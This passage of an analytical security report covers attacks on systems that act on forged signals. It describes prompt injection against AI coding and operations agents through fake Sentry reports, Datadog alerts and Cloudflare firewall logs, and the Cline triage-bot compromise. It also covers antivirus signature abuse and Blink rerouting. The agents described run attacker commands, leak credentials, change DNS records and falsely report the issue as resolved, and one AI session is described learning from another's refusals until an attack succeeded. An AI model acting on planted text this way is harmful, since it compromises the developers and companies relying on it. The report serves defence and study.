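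*Poisoning the Watchtower* tested a compromise, a filter that marked fields as untrusted and blanked out suspicious phrases but kept the rest. Across three kinds of task, the average success rate of planted text fell from 26.6 to 13.2 per cent. Marking the fields alone lowered it to 17.3 per cent, so the blanking added little. The logs were synthetic, and the figures do not cover full replacement, which would have removed the evidence along with the planted text. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) also filters log content but restricts the agent to a fixed list of actions, so planted text that gets past the filter cannot introduce a new command.

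## Fake bug reports that AI agents set out to fix

An error tracker collects crash reports from the browsers and phones of a company's users so that programmers can fix the faults. Most of the text in these reports comes from outsiders' devices, and an AI agent would have little to work on without it. In June 2026 Tenet Security, a young Israeli company, showed that a stranger could send a fake report to the error tracker Sentry and get a programmer's AI agent to run the stranger's code. Tenet named the attack Agentjacking. In August it presented a broader version, Ghostjacking, which also used firewall logs and monitoring alerts.

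Both were demonstrations, but in February a real intruder had already published an unauthorised version of the coding tool Cline, probably after getting in through an AI bot that sorted incoming bug reports.

### From a public key to a programmer's machine

A website that uses Sentry includes a key, called the data source name (DSN), in its public code. Visitors' browsers need the key to send crash reports, so anyone who opens the page can copy it. The key lets its holder submit reports but not read any. Whoever sends a report controls the error message and most of the technical detail around it, and Sentry cannot verify that a crash occurred.

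Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor can read these reports through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside services. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes an attack in which the attacker formats a fake report to look like Sentry's own guidance, including a section that offers a resolution. When a developer later asks the agent to fix unresolved Sentry errors, the agent retrieves the report, treats the resolution as Sentry's advice and runs the command in it with the developer's permissions. A malicious command could collect cloud keys, passwords for code repositories and anything else the developer's machine can reach.

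This resembles the false diagnosis that AIOpsDoom plants in server logs, but a crash report gives the attacker more room than a log field because it can run to many lines and readers expect it to describe a fault.

Tenet also told the agents in their standing instructions to treat such data as untrusted, but they still ran the code. Tenet's chief executive, Barak Sternberg, said in an interview with TechSpective (2026) that the agent treats the fix as the result of its own investigation, so it doesn't apply the warning about outside data. That is a guess about the model's internal reasoning, but it is consistent with the AIOpsDoom tests, in which agents added real details to planted explanations.

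### What Tenet counted in June

Press accounts of Agentjacking repeat three figures: 2,388 exposed organisations, an 85 per cent success rate and more than 100 agents that acted.

Tenet found the public keys of 2,388 organisations and judged them open to fake reports. A fake report could do harm only if a developer at the organisation had also connected an agent to Sentry and allowed it to run commands. The figure does not show how many had done so.

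Tenet counted an attack as successful if the agent ran Tenet's test code, a stricter standard than the one for AIOpsDoom, where a harmful recommendation was enough. According to Hackread's *Agentjacking* (2026), the agents downloaded and ran a package that Tenet controlled. *Agentjacking* (2026), an analysis that appeared within days of Tenet's post, adds that the package looked for files that hold credentials and notified Tenet's server if it found any. VPN Central's *Agentjacking Attack Can Trick AI Coding Agents Into Running Hacker-Controlled Code* reports that Tenet collected limited metadata and left the secrets alone.

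*Every Step Was Authorized* (2026), by the consultancy Propelex, attributes the 15 per cent of attempts that failed to agents that paused for confirmation before running an unfamiliar command. If that is right, the agents' settings stopped these attempts without any agent needing to recognise the report as fake.

The accounts disagree about what the third figure counts. The Hacker News (2026) treats it as the size of the test, while Tenet treats it as the number of successes:

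| Account | What "more than 100" refers to |
|---|---|
| Tenet Security | Agents that acted on fake errors |
| Hackread | Organisations whose agents ran the test code |
| The Hacker News | Organisations that Tenet tested |
| *Agentjacking* | Copies of coding agents that Tenet tested |
| Propelex | Consenting organisations that Tenet tested |

Tenet's version should carry the most weight because Tenet ran the tests. But more than 100 successes at a rate of 85 per cent would take about 120 attempts, and none of these accounts gives the number of attempts. The two figures may come from different tests. Someone who sends fake reports to other companies can count the machines that run the code, but cannot see when an agent reads a report and declines to run the code, or when no agent opens the report. Tenet would have had to watch the agents at work to calculate a success rate, so the 85 per cent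 probably describes agents that Tenet ran itself or could observe. In that case, it is the chance of success once an agent has read the report. The chance that a fake report sent to a random company leads to anything must be lower.

It is also unclear whether the organisations agreed to take part. Of the accounts in the table, only Propelex's describes them as consenting. In its summary, Tenet refers to "controlled testing", which could mean that it had an arrangement with the companies or only that the code was harmless. It also reports confirmed execution at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. Tenet advertised its webinar on the attack as offering "real findings from the wild". VPN Central mentions that the test traffic carried responsible-disclosure labels, which would be most useful to recipients who did not know about the test. This evidence suggests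 that at least some of the organisations had not agreed in advance, but it doesn't prove it.

Tenet has a commercial interest in the result because it sells protection for AI agents. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported Tenet's launch on 17 June, about a week after the post. There is little reason to doubt that the attack works, because Pasquini and colleagues, Shah and others had already found that agents act on planted text, but Tenet is the only source for the rates and counts.

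The claim that no security product can catch the attack deserves more doubt, because strict network rules could stop two of its steps. Tenet argues that firewalls and security software on the developer's machine have nothing to detect, since every step is authorised. That is fair for the fake report, which arrives like any other crash report. But the developer's machine then downloads an unfamiliar package from a public registry and sends data to a server it has never contacted before. In August, Tenet itself advised denying outbound connections by default, which it said was enough by itself to stop the download and the leak, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026).

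### Sentry's reply

On 3 June, Tenet told Sentry about the attack. By Tenet's account, Sentry acknowledged the problem the same day but declined to fix it at the root, calling it "technically not defensible". Sentry did add a service-wide filter that blocks the particular text Tenet had used. *Agentjacking* points out that an attacker could get round the filter with slightly different text. It also notes that in mid-June Tenet was the only source for this exchange and Sentry had made no statement.

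Tenet reported that Sentry considered model makers responsible for the fix. VPN Central adds that Sentry describes its MCP connection as meant for coding agents with a person in the loop, so an agent that runs commands unsupervised is arguably outside its intended use.

Sentry has a good case, since it cannot verify a crash on a stranger's computer, and a filter on the text would face the same difficulty as the detectors that missed AIOpsDoom's entries. But Sentry knows which words arrived through a public key and which its own software wrote. If it clearly separated the two in the reports it sends to agents, a stranger's text could no longer pass for Sentry's advice. An agent might still follow that text, as Tenet's experience with standing instructions suggests.

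Sternberg accepted that Sentry could not solve the problem alone. He told TechSpective that Sentry cannot see what a customer's agent does with a report after delivery, and that Anthropic doesn't know enough about each customer's business to tell a legitimate package from a malicious one. He compared the situation to early cloud computing, when providers and customers took years to agree on who was responsible for securing what. For now, only the customer controls both what the agent reads and what it may run. Sternberg advised listing the data that each agent reads and looking first at the tools that take in data from the public.

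### A blocked request that still reaches the agent

Tenet presented Ghostjacking on 9 August at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Its first target was Cloudflare, which carries about a fifth of web traffic and blocks malicious requests with a web application firewall.

The firewall logs each request it blocks so that security staff can see what attackers have been trying. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* explains that the request is recorded word for word, including the line that identifies the visitor's browser, even though it never reaches the website. The attacker therefore wants the request to be blocked, since one that looked harmless might not appear among the blocked events that an analyst later reviews.

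According to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, the planted text was made to look like the output of a security scanner that had found a fault in the company's DNS records. Browsers and mail servers use these records to find which machines to contact for a domain name. When a user asked the agent to review the log, the agent changed the records to fix the supposed fault. The change allowed the attacker to receive the company's web traffic and email.

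The agent then reported the issue as resolved. The analyst had asked for a review of blocked requests and was told that the agent had found and fixed a problem, which is a reason to close the case. The analyst would have to compare the DNS records with their intended values to discover what had really happened. Nothing in the agent's report indicates that this check is needed, because the agent made the change that the forged finding called for.

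Tenet said the attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code, using the set-up that Cloudflare recommends. SC Media also gives the rate as 90 per cent and identifies the model as Claude Sonnet 4.6. If Tenet ran just ten trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55 per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

In Shah's LogJack tests four months earlier, the same model never copied a planted command exactly. The wording may explain much of the gap, since Shah's texts were fixed and an attacker can keep revising. The agents also had different tools, and the two tests counted success differently. SecurityWeek describes a separate laboratory test in which Tenet had one AI session write attacks for another. The first session used each refusal to work out what the second would accept, until an attack succeeded. Tenet has not said in these accounts that it found the Cloudflare text this way.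 Still, the contrast is a reason not to treat a low score on a fixed benchmark as protection against an attacker who adapts.

The Cloudflare attack also depends on the agent having permission to read the firewall's log and change the DNS records. SC Media reports that Tenet found 48 organisations, six of them confirmed members of the Fortune 500, with a set-up that might be susceptible. Infosecurity Magazine made a far larger claim, that half of the Fortune 500 are vulnerable, which seems to come from the share of those companies that use Datadog (48 per cent) or Cloudflare (42 per cent). A company that uses Cloudflare's firewall is exposed to this attack only if it also gives an agent those permissions.

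### When one AI vouches for another

The attack on Datadog, a monitoring service, resembled the one on Sentry. Datadog issues keys that let websites send in their own logs, and Tenet found more than 2,700 of them in public. Tenet used such a key to plant a fake urgent alert. When an engineer asked Claude Code to check for errors, the agent ran the command recommended in the alert, which gave Tenet access to secrets and cloud credentials in the test environment.

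Tenet's new attack on Sentry went through Seer, Sentry's AI agent, which analyses errors and suggests fixes. In SC Media's account, the coding agent Cursor asked Sentry about an error. Seer read the fake report and returned an analysis that presented the attacker's fix as Seer's own finding. Cursor then ran the attacker's package.

This relay undermines a defence that depends on knowing who wrote what. Even if Sentry labelled all text that came in through a public key, Cursor would receive a stranger's advice as a message from Sentry unless Seer carried the labels over into its analysis. A developer who checked the source of the recommendation would also find that Sentry's AI had made it.

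It also weakens Sentry's argument about where the fix belongs. In June, Sentry could say it had only delivered a report to somebody else's agent, but Seer is Sentry's own product, and Sentry decides what Seer reads and how it words its conclusions.

Tenet reported the attacks to Sentry, Datadog and Cloudflare in June. In a statement quoted by SC Media, Tenet's researchers said that the vendors had fixed what they could before the talk and had acknowledged that the underlying pattern "cannot be closed at their end". SC Media, SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine carry no statement from the three companies, so their position is known only through Tenet. Anthropic patched a flaw that Tenet had found in Claude Desktop, but that flaw allowed data to leak from a restricted environment and did not involve planted logs.

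Tenet also released a free tool, agent-jackstop, for Cursor and Claude Code. It blocks outbound connections by default, requires a person to approve every command and keeps commands from reading credentials. It also instructs the agent to treat data from its tools as untrusted, although that instruction had failed in Tenet's own tests. Blocking connections should stop the Sentry and Datadog attacks because the agent has to download something. It would do less against the Cloudflare attack, where the agent makes the harmful change through a connection the company deliberately gave it. It is safer in that case to withhold permission to change DNS records or have a person approve each change.

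### A person asks and the agent does the rest

These loops were only partly closed, because in each case that Tenet described in detail, a person asked the agent to look into something: a developer with a list of errors, an engineer checking alerts, an analyst reviewing blocked requests. The attacker forged the evidence but not the request, so they had to plant the text and wait, perhaps for a long time, until somebody asked. An attacker using AIOpsDoom did not have to wait, because its failed requests also set off the alert that started the agent.

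The person's involvement did little to protect the system because it came too early. A request to fix the unresolved errors gives the agent a reason to act as well as to read. After that, the agent chose the evidence and the repair, carried out the repair and judged the result. The failures that Propelex describes suggest that a person's intervention is most useful just before the command runs.

Hackread reports that Agentjacking also worked in automated cloud pipelines, where software can start an agent without anyone asking. Cline's bot started automatically too.

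### The break-in at Cline

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool with millions of users. Its developers use GitHub, a code-hosting site where anyone can open an "issue" to report a bug or ask for a feature. On 21 December 2025 they added a bot to sort new issues. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the bot used Anthropic's Claude to analyse each issue and could run shell commands. Opening an issue started the bot and put the issue's title straight into its prompt, so anyone who opened one could write part of the bot's instructions.

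Security researcher Adnan Khan noticed the weakness within days. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes his test on a copy of Cline's repository, using a bug report with a title worded like a tool error about a missing helper program. Claude installed the "helper", which was Khan's code, in every attempt.

The bot could do little damage directly, because it could read Cline's code and edit issues but not change the code. However, it shared a cache, a store of files that speeds up software builds, with the job that publishes Cline's nightly test versions. An intruder who had taken over the bot could put altered files in the cache, wait for the nightly job to use them, and steal the tokens Cline uses to publish its software. Khan found that the tokens for test versions could also publish ordinary releases. A stranger could therefore use the title of a bug report to reach the machines of Cline's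 users through two automated jobs, with no one at Cline involved.

Khan reported this privately on 1 January 2026 and tried to reach Cline three more times over the next five weeks. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the bot within half an hour.

By then somebody else had probably broken in. Between 31 January and 3 February several of Cline's nightly jobs failed in an unusual way, which Khan recognised as the mark of Cacheract, a tool he had released to demonstrate cache attacks. He was not the cause. The AI Incident Database (2026) reproduces his later statement that he did no overt testing on Cline's own repository. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), a reconstruction of the break-in, reports that on 31 January an account whose name closely resembled that of GitHub's automation opened and closed a series of test issues in that repository. On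 10 February an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they had working credentials for publishing Cline's software.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used one of Cline's tokens to publish version 2.3.0 of its command-line program on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript software. StepSecurity, a company that monitors software supply chains, noted that the release came from a user account instead of Cline's automated pipeline and lacked the usual cryptographic record of its origin. Cline compared the package with the previous version and found that the program was byte-for-byte identical and the only change was a script that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent.

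Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m., about eight hours after the bad one appeared. Particle.news' *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw*, a summary of other outlets' reports, puts downloads at roughly 4,000. Cline's code editor extensions, which it distributes separately, were not involved, and Cline found no sign that anyone had taken users' data.

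People who installed the release got an AI agent they had not asked for. The release contained no malicious code, as Cline stresses, but the intruder could have used the same token to publish something far worse.

An attacker certainly stole the token and published the unauthorised release, and probably used the bot to do it, though this is unproven. Khan wrote that it was unclear whether the intruder had come in through the bot, though it was "the most obvious path". Cline's post-mortem presents the bot as the way in, but it describes what an attacker could have done at each step rather than what this one did. The test issues and the failed nightly jobs fit this explanation well, and neither Khan nor Cline proposes another.

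### A clean-up that looked complete

The release on 17 February was possible because Cline had deleted the wrong npm token instead of the stolen one eight days earlier, while replacing its credentials after Khan's post. Cline then checked a management page on npm, which showed no active tokens. The stolen token was still active, but that page did not list it.

This signal was incomplete, not forged, and Cline's staff relied on it even after contrary evidence arrived. Khan had passed on the anonymous claim that the credentials still worked, but on 11 February Cline replied that it had revoked all of them. Cline now tests the credential itself after a replacement instead of relying on a dashboard.

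Cline also removed its AI triage bots and said any future ones would have read-only access and no shell. It stopped using caches in jobs that handle publishing credentials, and it replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a particular build. In its post-mortem, Cline described the original mistake, letting a language model run commands while it reads strangers' text, as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

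### Malicious use so far

As of early December 2026, the Cline break-in appears to be the only publicly confirmed one in which forged reports, logs or alerts probably misled an AI agent of this kind. *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands*, from PointGuard AI, an agent security company like Tenet, describes all the Ghostjacking attacks as controlled laboratory tests.

The lack of cases is only weak evidence that attackers are not trying. A company that lost its cloud keys to a fake crash report would see an ordinary command, run under a developer's name during normal work. To find the cause, it would have to connect that command to a report that a stranger might have filed weeks earlier. The early traces at Cline came to light because the project's build records are public and Khan, who already knew of the weakness, regularly checked them. Most companies keep such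 records private, so an outsider could not have spotted similar traces there.

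## Security software that deletes files on a forged signature

The planted diagnoses had to seem plausible to an operations agent, but an antivirus program is easier to fool. It may delete an entire harmless file if the file contains a fragment it associates with malware. In 2023, two researchers at the security company SafeBreach showed that a stranger could remotely insert such a fragment into a server's logs and databases, and that software from Microsoft and Kaspersky would then delete those logs and databases.

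SafeBreach tested endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, which run on a computer, detect threats and can automatically delete suspect files or quarantine them in a locked store.

### How a scanner matches a file to malware

Wressnegger, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *From Malware Signatures to Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks*, describe three ways scanners recognise malware. The first is a byte pattern, which is a sequence of bytes, perhaps with gaps, that the vendor has found in known malware. The scanner searches other files for it. The second is a hash, a short number computed from a whole file or a fixed part of it. In practice, any change to those bytes changes the number. The third is heuristics, which include all other methods, from counting instructions to machine learning.

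An outsider would struggle to make a harmless file match a hash, because the file would have to be identical to the malware wherever the hash applies. A byte pattern is looser, so it can catch many variants of the same malware, but it can also match a file that has nothing else in common with them.

Wressnegger and colleagues tested how often this happens by copying 1,147 byte patterns from the open-source scanner ClamAV and four unnamed commercial products into ordinary Windows programs such as Calculator and Paint. The scanner still flagged the program in 68 per cent of cases, though the rate ranged from 23 to 95 per cent depending on the product. The 23 per cent rate suggests that a scanner can use byte patterns and still check whether a pattern's context makes sense.

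The patterns also made scanners remove or block a log of failed logins, a mailbox and a browser's cookie store. Very few patterns worked on more than one vendor's product, so an attacker would usually have to know or guess which scanner the target used.

### Logs and databases deleted from outside

Bar and Cohen (2023), in *EDR = Erase Data Remotely by Cooking Unforgettable (Byte) Signature Dish*, started with Microsoft Defender, the security software built into Windows. Their attacker could use only a server's public interface, and submitted input containing a malware signature. When the server writes this input to a file, Defender detects the signature and deletes the whole file. The file may also hold every other customer's records, so the attacker can destroy far more data than they submitted.

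They then tried products that companies install on Linux servers, with mixed results.

| Product | Result |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Defender | Deleted logs and databases |
| Kaspersky EDR for Linux | Deleted logs and databases |
| AVG and Avast | Scanned only certain kinds of file, which limited the attack |
| Trend Micro | Reacted to the pattern in only one part of a file, which limited the attack |
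| CrowdStrike Falcon, Palo Alto Cortex XDR, SentinelOne | Not vulnerable to this route |

A single pattern worked against both Defender and Kaspersky, so an attacker would not have needed to know which of the two was running.

Bar and Cohen report remotely deleting MySQL, MariaDB, PostgreSQL and MongoDB databases in *EDR = Erase Data Remotely*, the slides for their 2024 update. Their 2023 post also names SQLite. Other tests, not all of them remote, removed web server logs, the Windows security log, a file that a virtual machine needs to start, and Defender's record of its detections. Deleting the logs could help an intruder as much as deleting the database, since investigators would check the logs first.

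Bar and Cohen say the last three products resisted the attack because they use machine learning instead of byte patterns. A fragment of malware in a large log presumably makes little difference to a model that weighs many features of a file. But the finding covers only this attack. Microsoft acknowledges that its more aggressive classifiers sometimes mistake normal files for malware, and someone may find a way to cause such mistakes on purpose. Techzine's *Vulnerability in Windows Defender leads to data loss* lists Cortex XDR as vulnerable, but both of SafeBreach's own accounts contradict this and deserve more weight.

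Techzine also says that an attacker must first have access to the files or databases. Microsoft's advisory on the second flaw contradicts this, describing an attack over the network that needs no account and no action by the victim. The advisory credits Bar and Cohen, which supports their account of a flaw that SafeBreach had an interest in presenting as striking, since it sells software for testing defences. Neither company has published a success rate or an estimate of how many real servers have the necessary combination of software and settings.

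### Two fixes and a longer list

Bar and Cohen reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2023, and Microsoft released a fix that April. The flaw is CVE-2023-24860 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-24860* (2023), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives it a severity of 7.5 out of 10.

The fix blocked the database attacks Bar and Cohen had reported but left the logs of web and file-transfer servers exposed. When they examined it in August, they found that Defender would still delete MySQL databases in an older storage format called MyISAM. Microsoft catalogued this bypass as CVE-2023-36010 and issued a second fix on 12 December, which made Defender recognise MyISAM data and not delete it. In January 2024 Bar and Cohen reported a way around that fix too.

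Their slides list what was still open after each fix:

| File at risk | After April 2023 | After December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Windows event log | Fixed | Fixed |
| MySQL database | Open for MyISAM only | Open |
| MariaDB, PostgreSQL and MongoDB databases | Fixed | Open |
| Virtual machine's configuration file | Fixed | Open |
| Logs of four web and file-transfer servers | Open | Open |
| Defender's own detection log | Open | Open |

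Six individual routes were open before the December fix and ten were open after it. Either the new version undid some earlier protection, or Bar and Cohen had found other ways to reach the same files.

According to Bar and Cohen, the December fix also caused Defender to let through known malware that someone had altered to resemble the exempt data. Exemptions generally have this problem, because the scanner has to recognise a harmless database by some feature, and malware authors can copy it.

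### A disagreement about severity

Microsoft rated the December flaw "Important", with the same score of 7.5. But it had earlier classed the attack routes its first fix left open as a "moderate" denial of service that it might address later. Kaspersky told SafeBreach that the behaviour could not count as a security vulnerability, though it planned improvements.

Kaspersky's position is understandable, since the product found a known pattern and removed the file, as designed. It is harder to accept because a company that loses its customer records over something a stranger typed will hardly care whether the software had a bug. "Denial of service" is also an odd label, because it suggests an interruption that ends when the attack does. A deleted database stays deleted until somebody restores a backup, and anything stored since that backup may be lost for good.

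After the third report, Microsoft said it had improved Defender's detection, remediation and built-in exclusions, and that its approach "strikes a good balance" between the risks and what users expect. Kaspersky later released a patch, according to Techzine, although SafeBreach would not guarantee that it was sufficient.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a retest of either product since April 2024, so it is unclear how many of the ten routes still work. There is no publicly confirmed case of a criminal using them. Microsoft's advisory recorded no known attacks in December 2023 but rated future exploitation "more likely".

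### Deleting, quarantining or waiting

A byte match is evidence of malware, and how much evidence should justify deletion depends on the cost of being wrong. Let $p$ be the probability that a file is malicious, $M$ the expected damage from leaving real malware in place, and $D$ the damage from deleting a harmless file. Deletion is the better bet only when

$$pM > (1-p)D.$$

For a program that somebody downloaded a minute ago, $M$ is large and $D$ is usually small, because the person can download it again. Deleting it on modest evidence makes sense. For a company's main database, $D$ may be enormous, while $M$ is close to zero if the suspect bytes are only text in a record that no program will run. An adversary with a forged signature will choose files like the database. This also makes the estimate of $p$ unreliable, because a pattern that is right 99.9 per cent of the time on ordinary files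 may be wrong every time on files the adversary picks.

Waiting can also do harm, because ransomware can encrypt a computer's files before anyone reads the alert. In *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, presented at a conference in 2013, Batchelder and Jia gave two reasons why Microsoft automates its defences: the volume of malware is high, and each piece circulates only briefly. If a person spent an hour on each detection, the attack would often be over before they decided. Microsoft says verdicts made in a fraction of a second have stopped large outbreaks, and it presents occasional false alarms as the tradeoff.

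Quarantine avoids most of this dilemma because it stops the file from running but keeps a copy. This lowers $D$ in the inequality and preserves most of the protection. According to Microsoft's current documentation, Defender acts on threats automatically by default, keeps quarantined files for 90 days and lets an administrator restore them. Some of the losses in SafeBreach's tests may have been recoverable this way. Bar and Cohen refer to deletion throughout, but one of their slides shows that Defender had quarantined the test file.

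An accident in 2026 shows the value of being able to undo a removal. After an update on 30 April, Defender flagged genuine DigiCert root certificates, which Windows uses to check that websites and programs are authentic. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*, reports that Defender removed the certificates from some machines and that IT staff had to work out whether the cause was a break-in or a faulty detection. Microsoft corrected the detection within days. Hanspal (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Incorrectly Flagged DigiCert Root Certificates as Malware*, told DigiCert's customers that the next update should restore the certificates automatically.

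A customer database stops working as soon as the software quarantines it, and restoring the file doesn't recover the sales or bookings lost in the meantime. A log that nobody misses for three months may pass the 90-day quarantine limit. Quarantine also takes up disk space. In July 2026, TechSpot's *Microsoft's patch for a Windows Defender 0-day* reported a researcher's claim that an attacker with a special set-up could make Defender quarantine huge files until the disk was full. Microsoft had not commented at the time.

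Customers can also turn automatic action off. Microsoft pointed to this option in its reply to SafeBreach, but in its documentation it warns against settings that leave detected threats in place, except in specialised environments such as industrial control systems, where automatic removal isn't practical and other protections exist. A company could instead exclude its database files from scanning, but real malware could then go undetected there.

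Wressnegger and colleagues propose several changes that avoid having to choose between the two risks for a whole machine. An application can keep each sender's data in a separate file, so that a match makes the scanner delete one email instead of the whole mailbox, although this is impractical for a login record. The application can also encrypt what strangers send before storing it, but this makes the stored data harder for engineers to read. Scanner makers can tie each pattern to the type of file in which it would be dangerous. In the long run, they argue, scanners should check that a pattern sits inside working malicious code. That seems the right aim, and the product that ignored most of their copied patterns suggests it is achievable.

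### False samples sent to the vendors

SafeBreach's attack put a known pattern into one victim's file. Someone had already found a way to reach far more computers by corrupting the evidence vendors use to make the patterns.

On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software began identifying three harmless programs as malware, including an installer for a Brother printer. Jia and Batchelder (2013) wrote in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* that the mistake affected hundreds of thousands of customers and that Microsoft corrected it within eight hours. The mistake resulted from an attack the day before, in which someone fed Microsoft's automated systems hundreds of clean files containing fragments of the detection patterns that Microsoft and other vendors used. The systems treated the files as malware and generated new signatures, which also matched the genuine programs.

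Many of the files arrived through VirusTotal, a service that runs suspicious files through many vendors' scanners and shares the results. Vendors used one another's verdicts as evidence, so one company's mistake could look like a consensus after a few others had copied it. Batchelder and Jia counted about 300 altered clean files in the first wave and roughly 2,000 junk files in the second, which began in late April. Two of the files turned up in an independent laboratory's collection for testing antivirus products.

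Microsoft then set its systems to detect such altered files, tightened the signatures it generated from them and stopped automatically crediting other vendors' detections. VirusTotal later worked with Microsoft on a list of known good files. As bit-tech's *VirusTotal, Microsoft team on false-positive eradication* explains, large software developers supply their catalogues, and VirusTotal alerts any vendor whose scanner flags a listed file. Such a list would help protect a printer installer, but it can't include a company's own database, which changes all day.

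### The allegations against Kaspersky

Nobody has publicly established who sent the files. *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, an August 2015 Reuters report carried by iTnews, describes an accusation of similar sabotage against Kaspersky Lab, the Moscow antivirus company. Two former employees, who asked not to be named, said that for more than ten years, and mostly between 2009 and 2013, Kaspersky had secretly tricked rivals' products into disabling or deleting harmless files on customers' computers. They named Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets. They said staff added bad code to common software files and sent these anonymously to VirusTotal so that rivals would treat the originals as malware too. They also said the company's co-founder, Eugene Kaspersky, had ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish smaller companies that he believed were copying his work.

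Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied ever running such a campaign and called the accusations "meritless and simply false". It said it had itself been a victim in 2012, when an unknown source uploaded bad files to VirusTotal.

Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident. Batchelder, who led Microsoft's antimalware research, had told his staff not to look for the culprit, and he declined to comment on any role Kaspersky might have played. An Avast executive had earlier said he suspected malware writers who wanted some fun at the industry's expense.

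Two weeks later, Reuters described emails from 2009 in which Eugene Kaspersky allegedly urged an attack on AVG. According to techpartner.news' *Kaspersky allegedly threatened to 'rub out' rival, email claims* (2015), former employees said he meant tricking AVG's software into flagging harmless files as malicious. Kaspersky Lab replied that the emails "may not be legitimate" and again denied the campaign.

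Kaspersky does admit to one experiment. In 2010 it uploaded harmless files to VirusTotal, 20 by its own count, to show that rivals were copying its verdicts without checking them. Reuters, which puts the number at ten, reported that as many as 14 companies declared the files dangerous within a week and a half. The experiment shows that Kaspersky knew about the weakness and resented the copying, but it is not evidence of a secret campaign against files that people relied on, because Kaspersky publicised it at the time and used files that nobody needed.

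Boris Sharov, the head of Kaspersky's Russian competitor Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that his company had run a similar test. It sent slightly altered clean files to a testing laboratory and said openly that they were clean. Seven antivirus products flagged the files at once, and about half did so a week later. Dr.Web's own product never flagged them. Sharov doubted that Kaspersky had deliberately attacked anyone and questioned the timing of the anonymous accusations, given the tension between Russia and the United States. As a competitor, he had little reason to protect Kaspersky, but he also had no inside knowledge of the company. The allegation still rests on anonymous former employees and on emails whose authenticity Kaspersky disputes.

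## Networks that reroute or reconfigure on false signs of failure

Unlike an antivirus scanner, which can read the file it is about to delete, network equipment usually has to infer the state of a distant cable or a neighbouring phone mast from indirect signs. Outsiders can fake some of those signs, as researchers have shown for an experimental system that reroutes internet traffic and for automatic functions in 4G phone networks.

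### How Blink detects a broken path

A computer that sends data over the internet expects an acknowledgement. If none arrives, it resends the packet, and keeps retrying at longer and longer intervals. One sender resending a packet is weak evidence of a broken path, because networks lose packets all the time. But when a path does break, most of the senders using it start resending at about the same time. *Blink* (Holterbach, Costa Molero and colleagues, 2019) describes a system of the same name that uses this pattern to detect the break.

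Blink runs inside the switches that forward traffic. For each block of destination internet addresses, it samples 64 flows, where a flow is the stream of packets in one connection. When half of the sampled flows show retransmissions, Blink treats the path as broken and moves all traffic for that block to a backup path that the operator's policies allow.

This is much faster than ordinary routing, where routers learn of a distant failure from messages that other routers pass along. Meier, Holterbach and colleagues (2019) point out in *(Self) Driving Under the Influence* that routers can keep sending traffic into a dead path for hundreds of seconds before those messages arrive. Holterbach and colleagues found that Blink could reroute realistic traffic in under a second, and they ran it on a real switch. It also avoided needless rerouting when the traffic was noisy, but an attacker, unlike random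 noise, can produce retransmissions to suit the rule.

Ordinary routing is slow, but few people can send messages to its routers. Blink takes its control signals from the traffic passing through a switch, which anyone with an internet connection can send. Meier and colleagues compare this to the telephone system in the 1960s, when people made free long-distance calls with "blue boxes" that played the network's own control tones down the line. Phone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel.

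### How malicious flows take over the sample

Meier and colleagues worked out how an attacker who controls some ordinary internet-connected computers could mislead Blink. Those colleagues included Holterbach, Blink's lead author, so the analysis comes partly from someone who knew the system well and had no interest in making it look bad.

Blink's weakness is in how it refreshes its sample. When a sampled flow ends or goes quiet, Blink replaces it with another, and every 8.5 minutes it resets the whole sample. Ordinary flows leave quickly, after an average of 8.37 seconds in the traffic that Meier and colleagues used as their example. A malicious flow that stays active keeps its place until the next reset, so the number of malicious flows in the sample can only grow between resets.

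Let $q$ be the malicious share of the flows, $t_R$ the average time an ordinary flow stays in the sample and $t_B$ the time between resets. The probability that a malicious flow holds a given place by the end of that period is

$$p = 1 - (1-q)^{t_B/t_R}.$$

The exponent is roughly the number of times a new flow takes over the place, and $(1-q)$ raised to that power is the chance that the new flow is ordinary every time. Since the 64 places fill independently, the number occupied by malicious flows follows a binomial distribution.

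When 5.25 per cent of flows were malicious, they made up half of the sample after 172 seconds on average, well before the reset. Meier and colleagues then ran 50 simulations on a virtual network with a working version of Blink, 2,000 ordinary flows and 105 malicious ones, and the results agreed with the calculation. Once half of the sampled flows are malicious, the attacker can make Blink reroute by sending fake retransmissions on them.

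Meier and colleagues call five per cent of the traffic to a busy destination substantial, but they think a small botnet (a group of hijacked computers) could supply that much even for the most popular destinations. The attack is harder when ordinary flows last longer, because places in the sample open up less often.

The analysis covers how easily an attacker can cause a reroute, but covers the resulting harm in less detail. Blink only uses backup paths that the operator already allows, so the attacker cannot send the traffic anywhere else. Users may notice nothing if the backup path has plenty of capacity, but they get poor service if it is slow or overloaded. An attacker who controls part of the path could also read or block the traffic on it, a possibility that Meier and colleagues raise but did not demonstrate.

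### Telling a real failure from a fake one

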